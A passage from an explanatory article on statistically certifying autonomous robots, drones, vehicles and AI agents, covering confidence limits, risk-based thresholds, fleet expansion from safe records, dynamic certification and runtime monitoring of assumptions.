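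| Hospital blood samples | 20,000 | 200 | Porters lose 20 samples |
| Medicine for homes cut off by a flood | 300 | 3 | No medicine arrives |

If the trials represent all three settings, the same limit justifies using the robot to deliver post and medicine but not blood samples. Losing a medicine delivery is worse than losing a letter, but delivering no medicine at all would be worse still. The hospital's porters lose only 0.1% of samples, so the robot would need a limit of 0.1% to replace them. It may already be that reliable, but 299 trials are too few to show it.

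According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the rules for self-driving cars in UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 also take human driving as the baseline. The EU rule ties the comparison to the car's operational design domain, but the UN rule doesn't. Without that link, a car that drives only on motorways could look safer than the average human driver because motorways are safer than other roads.

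US launch rules show how a threshold can follow from the harm a failure would cause. A flight safety system ends the flight of a rocket that strays off course. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for the part that terminates the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes newer rules that depend on the number of casualties expected if the rocket fails. The strictest requirements apply when that number is above 0.01, and lighter ones apply when it is between 0.001 and 0.01. A rocket over open ocean can therefore qualify with a less reliable system than one near a town.

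The confidence level should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks deploying an unsafe AI model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the regulator starts from even odds, a clean test result must be at least 100 times less likely for an unsafe model than for a safe one. In the paper's calculation, this takes 915 tests if the harm rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

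Serious and minor failures also need separate thresholds. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets one for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong currency, and approves the system only if every upper limit is low enough. If the limits all have to be correct together, they need the same correction as the cells of a noise grid, but the approval decision alone doesn't require it. An agent that exceeds any threshold can be approved only if it passes that test by luck, which has a probability of at most δ. The noise grid needed the correction because the buyer could use whichever cells passed. Extra requirements make false rejection more likely, since a good agent has to pass them all.

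Some failures should end the assessment. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a car that breaks a prescribed rule fails, however well it does elsewhere. Testers assess the remaining risks by likelihood and severity only if the car passes the prescribed tests.

### When difficult conditions have a weak limit

An agent may have a good limit in clear weather and a poor one in fog, and pooling the results can hide this difference. The tester should check whether the fog limit is poor because the agent failed or because it had few trials.

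Suppose the threshold is 5%. The delivery robot that completed 20 foggy trips without a failure had an upper limit of 13.9%. If another robot fails six of its 20 trips, the 95% lower limit on its failure probability is 14.0%. Neither robot qualifies, but only the second robot's results show that it is dangerous in fog. The first robot's failure probability, like that of the car on the noise grid, could be above or below the threshold.

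The first robot needs 39 more foggy trips without a failure to lower its limit to 5%. Extending the test doesn't raise the false acceptance rate, because the robot couldn't have been approved after 20 trips and still has to pass 59 in a row. More trials are the obvious choice if the simulator represents fog well.

Another option is to exclude fog from the operational design domain, as Diller and colleagues recommended doing with areas where there are civilian bystanders for their drone. The operator then depends on detecting fog. If a fifth of planned trips are foggy and the detector misses one foggy trip in ten, 2% of planned trips will still take place in fog. The robot also has to stop safely if fog arrives during a trip.

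Human reviewers can handle the difficult cases, but their accuracy needs testing too. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates company agents that pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. An arrangement qualifies only if the 95% lower limit on its reliability meets the target. The limit uses the exact binomial method for the cases the agent handles, but the reviewers' accuracy is an assumption. Suppose reviewers handle 40% of cases and the tester assumes they are right 95% of the time. If they are right only 80% of the time, the true reliability is 6 percentage points lower than assumed, and more testing of the agent won't reveal the difference.

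Supervised trials also can't justify removing the supervisor. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that they bound the failure rate with review in place, while the operator needs the rate without it. One remedy is to record the action the agent chooses before the supervisor steps in, and count each dangerous choice as a failure.

The remaining option is a small supervised release, which exposes few people and produces evidence from real use.

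### Expanding a fleet on its own record

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how quickly such a release can grow. They work out how much longer a fleet can operate with, for example, a 95% chance of no mishaps, and call this amount of operation the confidence horizon.

The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, like the one for road tests. Here the assessor states how confident they are that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap.

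Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the design has no faults. The fleet has since completed 1,000 trips without a mishap and is due to make 5,000 more. Of 1,000 such designs, 900 have no faults and complete every trip. The least favourable assumption is that each of the other 100 has a mishap about once in 2,700 trips. A higher rate would probably have caused a mishap already, and a lower one would make a mishap in the next 5,000 trips less likely. About 69 of the 100 complete the first 1,000 trips without a mishap, but only about 11 complete all 6,000. So 969 designs have a clean record after 1,000 trips, and 911 of those, or 94%, complete the next 5,000 without a mishap.

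The result depends on the ratio of future to past operation. This table shows how confident the assessor must be beforehand that the system has no dangerous faults:

| Future operation ÷ past operation | For a 90% chance of no mishaps | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A failure-free record is most useful for predicting safety in the near future. In the bottom row, the assessor needs almost as much confidence before the fleet starts operating as they want afterwards.

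For a 90% chance of no mishaps, the exact binomial limit requires about 28 past trips for every future one, while an assessor with 84% prior confidence needs only one past trip for every five future ones. The difference comes from the prior confidence, which needs its own evidence.

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles for mines or factories operate for 24 months without a mishap, which is 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, the horizon is five times that, or 600 vehicle-months, which would last five vehicles ten years. If ten new vehicles start work every month, it lasts only about ten months, although it grows again as the larger fleet operates without mishaps. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

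For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be confident that the software has no faults. In another example, the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. A car with that rate is nearly as safe as a faultless one for about the first 100 vehicle-months, since the expected number of accidents over that period is only 0.01. To keep a 90% chance of no accidents, the company can run three times as much as it already has. After running one car for a month, it can run three cars the next month, and after those four vehicle-months, it can run nine cars the month after that.

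The calculation assumes that the system and its use don't change. A summer driving record doesn't justify operation in winter, and one test car can't sample every region where a future fleet will drive.

The record must also be accurate. Bishop and colleagues prefer to count potential accidents, but acknowledge that assessors may have to rely on reported serious accidents. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the conservative approach to cases where assessors are unsure which types of failure have occurred.

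A single accident invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system wasn't faultless. This strict standard is sensible in the early months, when a good car should have no accidents, but even a fleet of acceptable cars will eventually have one if it drives far enough. The method therefore suits limited fleets in controlled places, or the first stage of a larger release.

### Approving uses and places separately

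An approval can also expand to new tasks and places. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose certifying particular combinations of use and context and revising the list as evidence arrives. Some combinations would carry the label "do not use", and others would require extra oversight. They compare this with the approval of medicines, which regulators first allow for limited uses under close supervision.

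One example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. A robot is making deliveries on the ground below, so the drone could land on it. In a suburb the connection rarely drops, but in a city concrete buildings block the signal. A certificate could cover suburban deliveries but not city ones. The designers could also change the drone so that it lands on prescribed rooftops, then test it in the city again.

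Testing has three stages, and developers can return to an earlier one when they learn something new. They begin with models and laboratory tests. They then test the agent under close control in real or highly realistic settings, including hard conditions to find out where it fails. Finally, they deploy it in the approved combinations and gradually reduce the monitoring.

Each new combination, like each cell of a noise grid, needs fresh random trials for its own confidence limit, and the error rate must be adjusted for the number of combinations tested.

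### Checking the test assumptions during use

A safety certificate that assumes clear weather is useful only if someone notices when the weather changes. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argued in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that systems checked before deployment also need monitoring afterwards, because developers can't confirm their assumptions about an environment until they know what it will be.

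Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof depends on six assumptions:

1. The vehicle's state is one that the proof covers.
2. It moves as the model predicts.
3. Its error in measuring the distance to an obstacle is within a known limit.
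4. Its errors in locating the pipeline are within known limits.
5. It doesn't miss obstacles.
6. It doesn't report obstacles that aren't there.

A monitor estimates the probability that each assumption currently holds. Ruchkin and colleagues call this probability "confidence", but it is different from the confidence level of a limit. A strong current could violate the second assumption, and murky water could violate several of the others at once.

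A violated assumption doesn't always put the vehicle in danger. If it has detected no obstacle, an error in measuring obstacle distance is irrelevant, and so is the risk of a false alarm. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. (The paper's formula swaps the fifth and sixth assumptions, but its explanation makes the intended rule clear.)

Combining the estimates is harder because the result depends on whether the assumptions tend to fail together. If five assumptions each hold with 98% probability, the probability that they all hold is about 90% if they are independent, but could be as high as 98% if they always fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues only outline the system. A follow-up, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), implements monitors and studies how to combine their estimates while keeping the result accurate.

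The same approach could protect a simulation-based limit. A robot certified for actuator noise of up to 5% could measure that noise and stop when the noise exceeds 5%. But developers can only monitor assumptions they have thought of, and stopping has to be safe. ispace's lander checked its altitude readings, but its software rejected the accurate sensor's data and relied on a wrong estimate.

Many vehicles also have safety monitors that intervene when a collision seems likely. Bishop and colleagues warn that adding a monitor doesn't make safety easier to demonstrate, because its effectiveness depends on the vehicle it protects. Suppose an agent would fail on 1% of trips, and its maker says that a monitor prevents 90% of those failures, leaving 0.1%. Showing the monitor's 90% effectiveness at 95% confidence takes at least 29 potential failures, all of which the monitor must catch, because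 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. The agent needs about 2,900 trips to produce that many, almost as many as the 2,995 needed to show a 0.1% failure rate directly. Provoking failures in a simulator is quicker, but those may be easier for the monitor to catch than natural ones.

### How much weight the limit should carry

The case for a binding threshold is that it prevents a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing its results. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that the EU AI Act and other major frameworks require evidence of safety without setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test would then give a pass-or-fail result that outsiders could check. This separates the political decision about risk from the engineering measurement, and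 the test works even if the developer keeps the model's internals secret.

Levy and Perl cite aviation as a precedent, since critical aircraft functions must fail no more than once in a billion hours. But Bishop and colleagues point out that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed strict engineering practices, and don't require statistical proof that software meets this figure. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, at 95% confidence. The precedent therefore supports setting a maximum failure rate, but not relying on a confidence limit to show that a system meets it. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that their result depends on how testers sample the inputs, and that their method assumes a normal distribution, which some systems don't follow.

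A confidence limit covers only the doubt due to chance, so some people favour a wider safety argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates that break a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" into smaller claims, each supported by reasoning and evidence. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why the evidence may not support the claim. For example, a company might use 299 failure-free trials to claim that its robot fails on at most 1% of foggy trips. A reviewer could object that the simulated fog is too thin, that the trials repeat the same ten scenes, or that the software has since changed. The company would have to answer each objection or make a weaker claim.

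This approach could have exposed the mismatch between ispace's simulations and its new route, which no confidence limit would have revealed. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether the answers are good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence in such an argument as a research topic, and the judgement is often qualitative. A fixed threshold for the parts that testers can measure makes it harder to hide a weak test in a persuasive document.

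Others consider simulated limits too weak to certify an agent and would rely mainly on monitoring after release. This view is strongest for self-driving cars, where the acceptable death rate is too low to demonstrate before release and both software and roads keep changing. Monitoring can detect conditions that nobody simulated, but it can't justify the first trip, and some failures leave no time to respond. A planetary lander gets only one attempt, so its engineers have to rely on evidence from before the flight.

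These approaches work well together for an agent that can first be deployed on a small scale. A limit above p* should rule out unsupervised use, even if the rest of the safety argument is persuasive. A limit below p* should allow use only in the tested conditions, and only if the argument for the simulator is sound and someone monitors those conditions.

The US Department of Defense recommends a similar combination in its September 2025 guidebook. Testers collect their evidence in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case, and update it as the system develops. They can then certify the system one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications during training, and withhold certification for tasks where it hasn't proved trustworthy. Under this scheme, REBAR's search drone might qualify for empty terrain but not for towns.

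The guidebook also recommends "runtime assurance", in which a simple, predictable program surrounds the autonomous software and can take control to put the system into a safe state. This lets testers explore risky behaviour with less danger, but the guidebook notes that the boundary of safe behaviour is difficult to define.

Testers can also plot failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. The guidebook warns that most models for such curves don't account for changes in the environment. A team could use a curve to plan when its drone might be ready for fog, but approval would still require trials in fog with the version that will fly there.
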